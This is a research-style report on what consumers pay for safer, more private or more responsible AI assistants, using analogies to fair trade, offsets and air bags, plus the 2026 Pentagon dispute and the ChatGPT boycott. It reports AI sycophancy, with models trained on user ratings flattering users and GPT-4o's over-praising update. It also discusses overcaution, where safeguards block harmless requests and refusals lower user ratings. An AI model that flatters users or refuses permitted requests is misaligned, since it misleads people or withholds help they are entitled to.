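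Each student bought only once, and neither store drew attention to privacy. How prominently privacy is displayed may matter a great deal. In a 2007 Carnegie Mellon University study, people paid about $0.60 extra to buy from privacy-friendly retailers, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog on which one of the Berlin experimenters described their work. The search engine in that study showed each shop's privacy rating in colour, on a four-star scale. Buyers in the Berlin experiment had to notice the difference between two order forms and work out what it meant.

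### Air bags before the law required them

Car buyers could first buy air bags in the 1970s. General Motors told the American government in 1970 that it would fit them to all its cars by 1975, but it built only about 10,000 cars with them, all large models, in the 1974 to 1976 model years. It then stopped, citing weak demand. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a background paper from the early 1980s, reports that company officials admitted demand was weak partly because the company had failed to promote the air bags.

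Demand for air bags looked much stronger by the early 1990s. American rules for the 1990 model year required every new car to have either a driver's air bag or automatic seat belts, so manufacturers could still leave air bags out. The law did not require driver's air bags in all new cars until the 1996 model year.

In *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012) compared the prices of used cars of the same model built just before and just after the manufacturer added air bags. They estimated that a driver's air bag raised the price by between $2,000 and $8,000 in 1991, measured in 2010 dollars.

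These sums are plausible given how much an air bag reduces the risk of death. A driver's air bag lowered the risk of a death in the car by about 20 in a million for each year of driving, or 1 in 5,000 over ten years. If 5,000 buyers each pay $2,000 for that reduction, they spend $10 million to prevent one death. In the published version, Rohlfs and colleagues (2015) estimate that the median buyer's choices imply a value of $9 million to $11 million per death prevented, though they call the estimates imprecise.

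The premium for air bags fell by $300 to $1,100 a year and turned negative in the early 2000s. Much of this fall reflects growing supply. In 1991 few cars had air bags, so sellers could sell them all to the buyers who valued them most. As air bags spread, sellers also had to attract buyers who cared less about them, and the price dropped to what those buyers would pay. The keenest buyers may have valued air bags as much as before while paying less for them.

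Some buyers disliked air bags, probably because they distrusted them. News reports in 1996 and 1997 described the danger air bags posed to young children and shorter drivers. In a 1997 survey, 26 percent of respondents said their view of air bags had become less favourable over three years, while about 19 percent said it had improved.

Earlier news had the opposite effect. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, found that buyers became more willing to pay for air bags as they heard about real experiences with them from friends and the media. The share of consumers who said they would pay $500 for an air bag rose from 29 percent in 1990 to 44 percent in 1992. Mannering and Winston concluded that manufacturers offered air bags because customers would pay for them, but Chrysler, the leader among the big American companies in offering them, gave regulation as its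 main reason. Demand and regulation probably both contributed, since the rules required manufacturers to fit some kind of restraint and focus groups strongly preferred air bags to automatic belts.

### Why buyers paid in some cases and not others

| Good | Who mainly benefits | How the buyer can judge it | Extra cost | What buyers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair trade coffee | Farmers | Independent certification | $1 a pound, or 8–9% | One coffee kept its sales, the other lost 30% |
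| Flight offset | People affected by climate change | Description at booking | Depends on the flight | 4.46% of bookings included it |
| Delivery offset | People affected by climate change | Description at checkout | 24 cents | 13.5% of customers bought it |
| More private DVD store | The buyer | Comparing order forms | €1 | 3 of 42 buyers chose it |
| Driver's air bag | Whoever drives the car | Crash statistics and news reports | $2,000–$8,000 in 1991 | Enough buyers paid to support the premium |

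Whether the benefit goes to the buyer does not explain these results by itself, and the size of the premium explains even less. Privacy and air bags both protect the buyer, yet students gave up privacy for €1 while drivers paid thousands of dollars for air bags.

Whether buyers can check the benefit seems to matter more. The students could see which data each store wanted, but not what harm sharing it might cause. Car buyers could read estimates of how many lives air bags saved. Coffee drinkers could not inspect a farm themselves, but a certifier did it for them.

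It probably also matters whether the seller offers the protection as an optional extra or builds it into the product. Someone who declines an offset still gets the flight they wanted, but a French Roast drinker who refuses to pay for fair trade has to switch to another coffee, which they may like less. This could explain why the third-party benefit did better in coffee than on flights, although the studies also differ in country, period and type of customer.

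### What carries over to AI

As with fair trade, buyers can't verify third-party safeguards in AI by using the product. The coffee results suggest that a credible certificate could win some customers at an equal price and keep part of them at a premium of around 8 percent, or $1.60 a month on a $20 subscription. Customers who choose an assistant mainly because it is cheap would probably behave like the blend's buyers.

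Rodemeier's result may be the most worrying one for AI. If customers reward a company for having safeguards but not for how much harm they prevent, the company has little commercial reason to do more than the minimum that earns the label. Buyers could learn to compare products by kilograms of carbon, but AI companies have no similar unit for misuse prevented, so their customers would find it even harder to compare companies' safeguards.

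The privacy experiment fits individual users of AI assistants fairly well, because they too give up personal information for an immediate benefit. It is a poor model for a bank deciding whether to let an AI company store its prompts, because the bank has lawyers, regulators and clients, and a data leak could cost it far more than the €1 at stake in the experiment.

Air bags are a good comparison for AI failures that are frequent and hurt the buyers, such as costly errors in a company's accounts. Buyers can hear about those failures from one another, as drivers heard about crashes. The comparison fails for rare catastrophes, which leave no accident record, and for misuse, which mostly harms people other than the buyers.

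None of these goods became noticeably worse at its main job because it was safer or more responsible. A carbon offset, for example, doesn't delay the flight. But an AI safeguard can block a harmless request or send it to a weaker model, so customers may leave even if they would gladly pay a higher price for safety. Fair trade coffee also changes little from year to year, while a customer who stays with a safer AI service may have to turn down a noticeably better rival every few months.

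## Surveys and choice experiments on what people would pay for safer AI

Researchers have begun to ask people what they would pay for AI services with particular safeguards. Most of this work concerns privacy, which protects the buyer. The most detailed study, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), is a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou works for Profound, a company that is not one of the AI providers in the survey.

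### How choices become dollar values

Zou used a *discrete-choice experiment*, a survey in which people choose between products that vary in price and features. Each person made six choices, each between two imaginary AI plans or neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether people review the conversations, whether the provider trains its models on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. Zou inferred what privacy was worth to participants from the plans they picked, without asking them directly.

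The analysis gives each plan a score:

score = a × human review + b × training + c × sponsored answers + d × price.

Each feature counts as 1 if the plan has it and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that someone picks plan A over plan B is

e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)),

and the coefficients a, b, c and d are the numbers that best fit everyone's choices.

Suppose human review lowers a plan's score by 0.45 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.04, which is roughly what Zou's results imply. If two plans each cost $20 and only one has human review, 61 percent of people pick the other, more private plan. Raising that plan's price by $11.25 (0.45 divided by 0.04) makes the two scores equal, and people split evenly. Human review is therefore as unattractive as an $11.25 price rise.

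Zou's own estimates are:

| Feature | Value per month | Change in the chance of choosing the plan | Choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | +11.6 points | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points | 16% |
| Price | | −1 point per extra $1 | 38% |

Participants valued privacy more when tasks were sensitive. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 a month for tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for tasks they considered highly sensitive. The value of avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35, while the value of avoiding sponsored answers barely changed. This suggests that participants were thinking about what each feature meant.

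Participants may have thought less carefully about the price than about the privacy features, since nobody was going to charge them. Taken literally, a coefficient of 0.04 per dollar means that 31 percent of users would pick a plan that costs $20 a month more than a rival with the same data practices, and few people would do that with their own money. General carelessness wouldn't distort the dollar values much, because it shrinks all the coefficients by about the same proportion. Neglecting the price in particular would inflate the dollar values. If a real bill made participants twice as sensitive to price without changing their sensitivity to privacy, the $11.20 would fall to $5.60.

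Zou also left "neither" answers out of the estimates, so the values describe people who would take one of the plans offered. People who think no plan is worth its price pay no premium, but they don't lower the average.

The most valuable feature may also conflict with third-party safety, because one way for a company to investigate suspected misuse is to have staff read the suspicious conversations. Zou's estimates don't separate that kind of review from any other, so they don't show whether users would object less to review meant to protect strangers.

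### What the same users had done about privacy

More than 80 percent of Zou's participants were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60 percent did not know whether their assistant was trained on those conversations. Only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

Zou attributes this gap to a lack of information. Users who knew their assistant's training policy had adopted an average of 0.34 more of five protective measures, such as using temporary chats and deleting their history, than otherwise similar users who didn't know it. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more measures. However, people who already want to protect themselves may be more likely to look up the policy, in which case telling everyone else about it would change less than these figures suggest. In the Berlin experiment with DVD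 stores, nearly all buyers gave up privacy to save €1, even though the order forms showed what information each store asked for.

Many people who use a paid plan don't pay for it themselves. Zou's survey gives these percentages of each assistant's users:

| Assistant | On a plan they pay for | On a plan their employer or school pays for | On any paid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25% | 7% | 32% |
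| Claude | 23% | 11% | 34% |
| Copilot | 8% | 20% | 28% |
| Gemini | 12% | 6% | 18% |
| Grok | 18% | 3% | 21% |
| Perplexity | 21% | 9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 5% | 20% |

Most users of every assistant pay nothing, so a company that charged for better privacy would often have to persuade people to start paying. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, half of the generative AI users who didn't pay said the main reason was that free tools were good enough. Another 17 percent cited price. Deloitte surveyed about 3,500 US consumers in all, according to MediaPost's *Deloitte*.

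Users can also protect themselves by not using AI for some tasks. In Zou's survey, concern about data use was the main reason respondents didn't use AI for personal advice. Avoiding AI in this way is less convenient for the user and brings no revenue to a safer provider.

### Bidding real money for a privacy label

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 participants choose between two baskets of goods in a simulated online shop, with a small amount of real money at stake. The standard basket earned them 40 cents. A basket personalised by an AI system earned them 70 cents, but they had to share personal data that might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. If it leaked, a later purchase cost them 60 cents more.

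Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, while others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 percent. In a neutral version, participants shared the same data but faced a random surcharge of 60 cents instead of a leak. Comparing the versions separates dislike of a leak from dislike of losing money.

When participants knew the exact chance, about half used the AI system in every version. When they knew only the range, 56 percent used it in the neutral version, compared with 42 percent when their answers about preferences might leak and 34 percent when their age, gender and income might leak. Vague privacy risks therefore deterred people, while equally vague risks of a surcharge did not.

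Participants then bid between 0 and 60 cents for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Since the bid didn't affect the price a buyer paid, the best strategy was for participants to bid exactly what the label was worth to them.

For someone who would otherwise take the standard basket, the label is worth 30 cents, because it lets them earn 70 cents safely instead of 40. Someone who would use the AI system anyway gains only protection from the leak. That protection is worth 18 cents (a 30 percent chance of losing 60 cents) plus whatever they would pay to avoid the leak for its own sake, but no more than 30 cents in total, because they could switch to the standard basket instead. Users of the AI system should therefore have bid less than non-users, but they bid more,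 an average of about 35 cents compared with 27 cents.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people are willing to pay, and even overpay, for credible verification. Two facts weaken this conclusion. Bids were about the same in the neutral version, where the money bought protection from a surcharge unrelated to leaks. And the middle of the permitted range was 30 cents, so random bids would also have averaged 30 cents.

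Participants then learned whether the leak or surcharge had occurred and could change their bids. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 6 or 7 cents on average, depending on the type of data, while those who had to pay the surcharge hardly changed theirs. These responses are stronger evidence that privacy itself mattered. The increases are only borderline significant, but they suggest that a leak can make people value protection more.

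In the second round, 80 percent of participants with the label used the AI system, compared with 43 percent of those without it. Some of that gap may be a selection effect, since people who bid more were more likely to get the label. Still, a guarantee that removes all doubt probably attracts customers as well as letting sellers charge more.

Real labels leave some doubt, and Erlei and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound. They cite research that found Apple's privacy labels didn't always match apps' actual policies. The leak in their experiment also cost participants a known amount within minutes, while the victim of a real leak may never learn what it cost or which company caused it.

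Researchers have used the same bidding method to measure trust in an AI tool's accuracy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid 50 cents if they succeeded. Someone who thinks the tool gives them an 80 percent chance of success should bid up to 40 cents. If errors lower that estimate to 60 percent, they should bid at most 30 cents. The 10-cent difference is a price for reliability, which is another kind of safety that protects the buyer.

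### Features that mainly help other people

Only one of these experiments compares what people would pay for a benefit to themselves with what they would pay for a benefit to others. In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) asked people to choose between personal AI assistants. Explanations help users understand why an assistant made a recommendation, while energy efficiency mainly benefits people affected by climate change. Participants valued explanations but hardly cared about energy efficiency. According to TUM, the Munich university behind the study, even minor costs cancelled out the appeal of explanations.

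*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar order of priorities among 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, and made 11 choices between systems with different ethical features. Privacy came first, followed by fairness and transparency. Avoiding harm was in the middle, and environmental sustainability and solidarity came last.

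The experiment had no prices, so it can't show what anyone would pay, but it does show how much people differ. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups, and the formula Zou used can turn each group's coefficients into predicted choices. For example, it can predict how each group would choose between two systems that are identical except that one promises to avoid harm and the other promises solidarity, the feature people valued least.

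| Group | Share of participants | Would choose the system that avoids harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety conscious | 8% | 89% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 54% |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 53% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 50% |

The 8 percent might be loyal customers for a company selling safer AI, although they may mainly want to protect themselves. People were most likely to be in that group when the scenario was medical treatment, where a mistake would harm them directly. Nearly half of all participants had almost no preference between the ethical features, apart from a slight one for systems whose developers take responsibility for them.

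### When safety makes the answer worse

An assistant can be made more private or energy-efficient without changing what it says, but making it safer can mean that it refuses some requests. People may value safety in general and still dislike the answers that result.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses data from PRISM, a set of conversations with AI models collected in late 2023. The 1,396 people in the analysis first rated the importance of various qualities, then scored 29,347 answers in total. On average, they rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100, below helpfulness and accuracy but above creativity.

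Among answers to the same question, their scores were about 2 points lower on a 100-point scale for a typical increase in refusals and disclaimers, but 5.6 points higher for a similar increase in length. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference.

People may still have been sincere about safety. Counting cautionary phrases is a poor way to measure it, and participants did not find answers with more of them safer. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions to measure each model's qualities, people gave higher scores to models that were strong in the qualities they had said they cared about. That result is an average over seven qualities, so it may not hold for safety alone. A company that makes its model safer by adding refusals will probably annoy even some customers who asked for safety.

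Users may even pay more for a model that is worse for them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four versions of an AI model. They then stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, between $0 and $10, though no money changed hands. They said they would pay 43 cents a week more, or about $1.90 a month, for a version trained on their own earlier ratings than for the standard one.

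Training on people's ratings made the models more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree. It also made their answers longer and more specific, so flattery alone didn't explain the premium. But after allowing for length, participants still rated more sycophantic conversations higher. Kirk and colleagues warn that traits people reward in a short test may harm them over time. The safety premium could be negative for a company that trains its model to contradict users when they are wrong.

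### Whether trusted companies earn more

Consultancies and academics often report that people who see an AI system as ethical trust it more and are more willing to use it. Carroll and colleagues cite several such findings, including one by the consultancy Capgemini, as a commercial reason to invest in ethics. But these findings are mostly correlations, and a good product can increase both trust and sales without any extra spending on safety.

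Zou's survey shows how hard it is to tell whether people are paying for trust or for performance. Among people who ranked both Anthropic's Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59 percent put Claude higher. Claude's users were also slightly more likely than ChatGPT's to be on a paid plan. However, because Claude handled a third of all coding tasks, many of its customers may be paying for good code.

Claude's users were also more likely to trust it, with 76 percent placing it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of people who knew about it but didn't use it. Using Claude may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it. Despite this trust, Claude was the main assistant for 7 percent of people who used AI assistants, while ChatGPT was the main one for 58 percent.

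Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about AI agents that would do everyday tasks such as booking travel. People who trusted an agent more wanted to hand over more of the task to it, as did people who expected it to save them money. These too are correlations, and they concern how much people would use an agent, not whether they would pay extra for one they trusted.

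### The missing price of preventing misuse or catastrophe

As of December 2026, no one appears to have asked AI users in a published study what they would pay to stop other people from misusing a model or to make a catastrophe less likely. The existing estimates are calculations of what society should be willing to spend.

American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses this figure to calculate that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who would give up 70 percent or more of a year's consumption to remove an immediate 10 percent risk of human extinction.

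These sums are a poor guide to what a customer would pay, because no single subscription removes the risk. Suppose 100 million subscribers could together eliminate a 1 percent risk of death by choosing safer assistants, each contributing equally. One person's choice would then reduce their own risk by an amount worth $100,000 divided by 100 million, or a tenth of a cent. Anyone who paid more would be doing it for other people, or because they didn't want to take part in the harm.

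Polls find strong support for safety rules. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 82 percent thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Respondents could agree with this statement without paying or giving up anything. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) used a more demanding method, in which people in seven countries weighed safety against innovation and other goals. Both studies measured preferences about regulation rather than purchases.

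People can reasonably support a rule that binds every AI company but refuse to pay extra for a product with the same safeguard, because a careless competitor could still cause the harm. Support for safety rules can therefore be high in polls even if buyers would pay almost nothing extra for safer AI.

### From a survey answer to a renewed subscription

Supermarket customers in Rodemeier's study said they would pay about 15 times as much for carbon offsets as their purchases implied. There is no reason to expect the same factor for privacy, and people may exaggerate less in a discrete-choice experiment than when asked directly. If the factor were the same, avoiding human review would be worth about 75 cents a month instead of $11.20. Nobody has yet checked Zou's values against real subscriptions, which Zou suggests doing when companies change their prices or privacy features.

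Surveys of current users also miss some of the people who care most about safety. People who avoid AI because of privacy or safety concerns could not take part in Zou's survey, although a safer product might win them over. Leaving them out probably makes the estimated average value of safety too low, while the fact that respondents don't actually pay makes it too high. It isn't clear how much either error changes the result.

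One-off choices are even weaker evidence of whether people would keep paying. Half of Zou's participants finished the survey within 11 minutes, so their six choices are closer to one decision made six times than to six months of renewals. If 60 percent of answers favour a more private plan, that could mean that 60 percent of people always want it, or that everyone picks it 60 percent of the time. If people chose again every month, the first group would keep paying indefinitely, but in the second case only about 1 person in 500 would choose the private plan 12 times in a row.

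The hypothetical plans were also otherwise equal in quality. People who switched between AI apps in 2026 could weigh a company's conduct against how well its assistant worked, what their friends used and how much of their history they would leave behind.

No study appears to have tracked what the same people would pay for AI safety over months or years. The closest is a follow-up survey of the PRISM participants. Between 2023 and 2025, the technology changed rapidly and the share of participants who used AI models every day rose from 5 to 32 percent, yet 92 percent agreed that their original descriptions of how AI should behave still reflected what they wanted. Kirk and colleagues asked about payment only in 2025, so the study can't show whether willingness to pay was as stable as these preferences.

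## How consumers of AI assistants have behaved

Most users in Zou's survey were on free plans, and paying customers are even rarer in the general population. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a report for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimates that 4.5 percent of US consumers had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026. The figure was 2.1 percent a year earlier, according to 赵's *a16z深度报告*, a Chinese account of the same research.

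Those few subscribers may also have to fund the safeguards on other users' conversations. Out of every 1,000 US consumers, nearly 500 use AI and about 45 pay for one of the three main assistants. If safeguards cost 30 cents a month per user, covering 500 users would cost $150 a month. Each subscriber would have to pay $3.33 of that, about 11 times the cost of the safeguards on their own account. Advertising could cover some of the cost instead, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026.

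The top tenth of spenders account for about half of what consumers spend on AI, and Moore finds that they mostly buy tools for coding, productivity and creative work. A safer assistant that is worse at those tasks would have trouble attracting these customers.

### What free users would give up

People can value a service highly without paying for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500. The average value of the tools rose from $98 a month to $124.50, and the median rose from about $3 to about $11.

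The average is so much higher than the median because a minority values AI very highly. In 2026, 12 percent of respondents turned down even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers, and it implies that a little over 40 percent would turn down $20, a typical monthly subscription price. Yet only 25.5 percent had a paid plan. Part of this gap may exist because the offers were hypothetical and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

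How much someone values an AI assistant is very different from how much extra they would pay for a safer one. Suppose a user values a plain assistant at $11 a month and can use it for free. If a safer one costs $3 a month, they will switch only if it is worth at least $14 a month to them. As AI improves, both assistants may become more valuable while the difference in value between them stays the same, and that difference limits how much extra a seller can charge for the safer one.

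Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude value AI tools. But they asked about losing every AI tool at once, so their results don't show how attached people are to a particular tool.

### The Pentagon dispute and the boycott of ChatGPT

In February 2026, a dispute over military use gave consumers an unusually public reason to prefer one AI company to another. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted Anthropic to let its models be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

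On Friday, 27 February, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract. President Donald Trump told federal agencies to phase out its technology within six months, and Hegseth called the company a "supply-chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal included the same core protections Anthropic had demanded.

The limits Anthropic defended are a form of third-party safety. They protect people the military might otherwise watch or attack, and they did not change the assistant that subscribers used.

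Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread on Reddit and X, and a boycott campaign called QuitGPT grew. Some of the anger had little to do with safeguards. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people leaving ChatGPT also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. Not everyone who left chose Anthropic, and one protester interviewed for Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* had moved to Google's Gemini.

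Users reacted within a day, according to estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. On Saturday, 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from the day before, and downloads fell 13 percent. Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent on the Friday and another 51 percent on the Saturday, when it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, gained only 9 percent over the same period.

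Some of Claude's new users also paid. Its in-app subscription revenue rose 28 percent on the Friday and 25 percent on the Saturday. The contrast with Gemini makes it likely that the dispute caused much of that weekend's surge, although Claude was already growing quickly.

### Why 295 percent is not a share of users

The 295 percent figure compares one day's uninstalls with the previous day's. It doesn't mean that ChatGPT lost a large fraction of its users.

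If an app has 50 million users and 50,000 of them delete it on an ordinary day, a 295 percent rise brings that to 197,500, or only 0.4 percent of users. If uninstalls then stay at three times their normal level for three weeks, the app loses about 2.1 million more users than usual, or 4.2 percent. That would be a serious loss, but far smaller than readers might infer from the headline.

The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less than the number deleting it. Its US daily users fell 13 percent on the Saturday and 5 percent on the Sunday, but Lee puts them only 2 percent below their level a week earlier. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and some people who delete it keep using the website or reinstall the app later.

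The campaign's own totals are even harder to interpret. QuitGPT's website said that 4 million people had joined the boycott (Pearl, 2026, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*). That total includes people who cancelled a subscription, pledged to leave, or shared a post. Someone who did all three might be counted more than once, and someone who only shared a post might still be using ChatGPT.

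Even a much larger boycott might have cost OpenAI little. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* describes a hypothetical boycott in which 10 million people leave. If 5 percent of them paid $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. Its revenue was already above $20 billion a year, or about $1.7 billion a month, so the loss would be 0.6 percent. Boycotters may be keener users than average, and if 20 percent of them paid, the loss would be 2.4 percent.

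### Whether the change lasted

Uninstalls stayed high for longer than a weekend, peaking at about three times their usual level in the week of 9 to 15 March, according to *State of AI 2026*, another Sensor Tower publication (Huang, 2026). Claude led in daily downloads only from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT then led every day until at least the report's publication in June, though by a smaller margin than before the dispute.

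Surveys also suggest that use of Claude rose and was still higher a month later, but they can't show that the dispute was the cause. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 3.0 percent of US adults used Claude weekly in early March, 4.4 percent in mid-March and 4.3 percent in early April. The first survey took place after the dispute had begun, each survey sampled different people, and the evidence for an upward trend was borderline.

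A separate Edison Research survey covering a longer period found that weekly use of Claude rose from 4 percent of adults in February to 9 percent in May, according to PPC Land. Weekly use of Gemini rose more in percentage points, from 25 percent to 38 percent, although Google took no comparable stand against the Pentagon.

Payment records are better evidence than app downloads because a subscriber has to keep paying. Indagari, a firm that analyses card payments, found that the number of consumers paying for Claude grew by about 75 percent between January and mid-May. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that growth continued after a spike in March. But according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*, the steepest rise ran from late January through February, so much of that rise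 came before OpenAI signed its deal.

The best evidence on retention is YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, which followed the same US subscribers from the end of December 2025 to the end of June 2026. Of the 40,857 who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude in December, 80.4 percent still paid for ChatGPT six months later. YipitData gives no retention figure for an earlier six-month period, so it is unclear how many of the rest would have stopped paying without the dispute. The records may also miss some cancellations.

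Another 2,439 people paid for both services in December. By June, they had divided like this:

| Subscriptions in June 2026 | Share of people who paid for both in December |
|---|---|
| Both | About 67.5% |
| Claude only | 24.7% |
| ChatGPT only | 5.0% |
| Neither | About 3% |

When these customers dropped one service, they were about five times as likely to keep Claude as ChatGPT. This strong preference lasted beyond the first wave of anger. But they were already paying for Claude before the dispute, perhaps because they liked it better for their work. Dropping ChatGPT also saved them money, so their choice doesn't show that they would pay a premium.

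Claude gained subscribers more slowly and lost them faster in July and August, while ChatGPT recovered after several product launches, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger*. In August, ChatGPT still had about three times as many paying US consumers as either rival. By then, new features seem to have mattered more to consumers than the dispute, though they had not necessarily forgotten it.

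### Other reasons for ChatGPT's falling share

ChatGPT's share of the global market fell to 46.4 percent by the end of May 2026, compared with 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude, according to Sensor Tower figures in *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* (2026). The fall began well before the boycott, so the boycott cannot account for all of it.

Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) tracked daily users of seven chatbot apps in the United States. ChatGPT's share fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026, and OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal only at the very end of that period. Gemini's share rose by about 12 percentage points over the same months. Google builds Gemini into Android phones and its search engine, so people can start using it without looking for an alternative to ChatGPT.

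Claude's churn, the share of users who stop using the app, had also fallen from 55 percent in August to 36 percent in February. Apptopia credits Claude's success largely to product improvements and advertising rather than support for Anthropic's stand. This explanation seems right for the months before the dispute but less convincing for the last weekend of February.

Anthropic advertised heavily in early 2026. Its Super Bowl adverts in February mocked OpenAI's plan to put adverts in ChatGPT. Claude was 42nd in Apple's app store before they ran, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it then rose into the top ten and stayed there. Huang puts Anthropic's US advertising spending in the first quarter at almost 13 times its level a year earlier, and OpenAI's at about nine times its own level a year earlier.

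An assistant can also lose market share while gaining users. ChatGPT passed 1 billion monthly users in May, when its share fell to 46.4 percent. Sensor Tower's shares match its user counts for each assistant, so someone who uses two assistants appears to count towards both. If 100 people use ChatGPT and 40 of them add Claude, ChatGPT's share falls from 100 percent to 71 percent without anyone leaving. Such overlap is common. The users Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed in 2026 had an average of 2.6 AI products each.

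No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the Pentagon dispute on switching between AI assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users and found that 11 of the 14 people who had made Claude their main assistant came from ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of an effect because the sample is tiny and most people who switch to any assistant will come from ChatGPT, which has the most users.

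### When users wanted fewer restrictions

Consumers have also pressured AI companies to relax safeguards. The best documented case concerns GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for its warm and sometimes flattering style.

More flattery did not always please users. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o praise people so heavily that many called it unusable, and the company reversed the update after a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, other users campaigned to get it back under the slogan "Keep4o". OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, quickly restored it for paying customers.

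*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment to the model, such as treating it as a companion, and about 13 percent described practical dependence on it. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others found it more creative than GPT-5. The protest can't measure demand for a less safe assistant, because these complaints weren't objections to safety and OpenAI had replaced the model as part of a product launch.

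*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes users in the campaign who wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse safety mechanisms, restrictions on the model's behaviour and automatic routing of conversations to other models. Others wanted the right to choose a model and keep it.

In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health. He promised a version that would behave more like the one people had liked, with a more human style for those who wanted it. Competition for users may have influenced this decision, although he did not say how many customers OpenAI had lost because of the restrictions.

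Posts can't fill that gap, because angry users may keep subscribing and others may cancel without posting. But OpenAI's response turned the disputed model into something people had to pay for. Anyone who then subscribed to get GPT-4o back was paying extra for the product with the weaker safeguard, a model that had drawn criticism for flattery. Similarly, people in the PRISM follow-up offered slightly more for a model that was more inclined to agree with them.

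Character.AI, which runs a popular service for companion chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. The company loses business from these users, but that doesn't show what buyers will pay for safety, because teenagers who lose access can't choose whether to accept the safeguard. Adults' behaviour would be a better test, since they may have to prove their age to keep using the same service.

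### What a switch at the same price shows

Most of Claude's new subscribers chose its $20 plan, which costs the same as ChatGPT's standard subscription. Both products also have free versions. A person could therefore support Anthropic's stand without paying more, much as supermarket shoppers could choose fair trade coffee at the same price as other coffee. Sales of the cheaper of two fair trade coffees fell sharply once it carried a premium.

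Switching assistants takes some effort, though Anthropic reduced it by letting people import the memories another assistant had stored about them. Suppose a customer spends an hour they value at $15 moving to Claude and expects to stay for a year. If they otherwise like the two assistants equally, Anthropic's stand must be worth at least $1.25 a month to them. If they already preferred Claude, it may be worth much less, because the dispute only prompted a change that would have suited them anyway.

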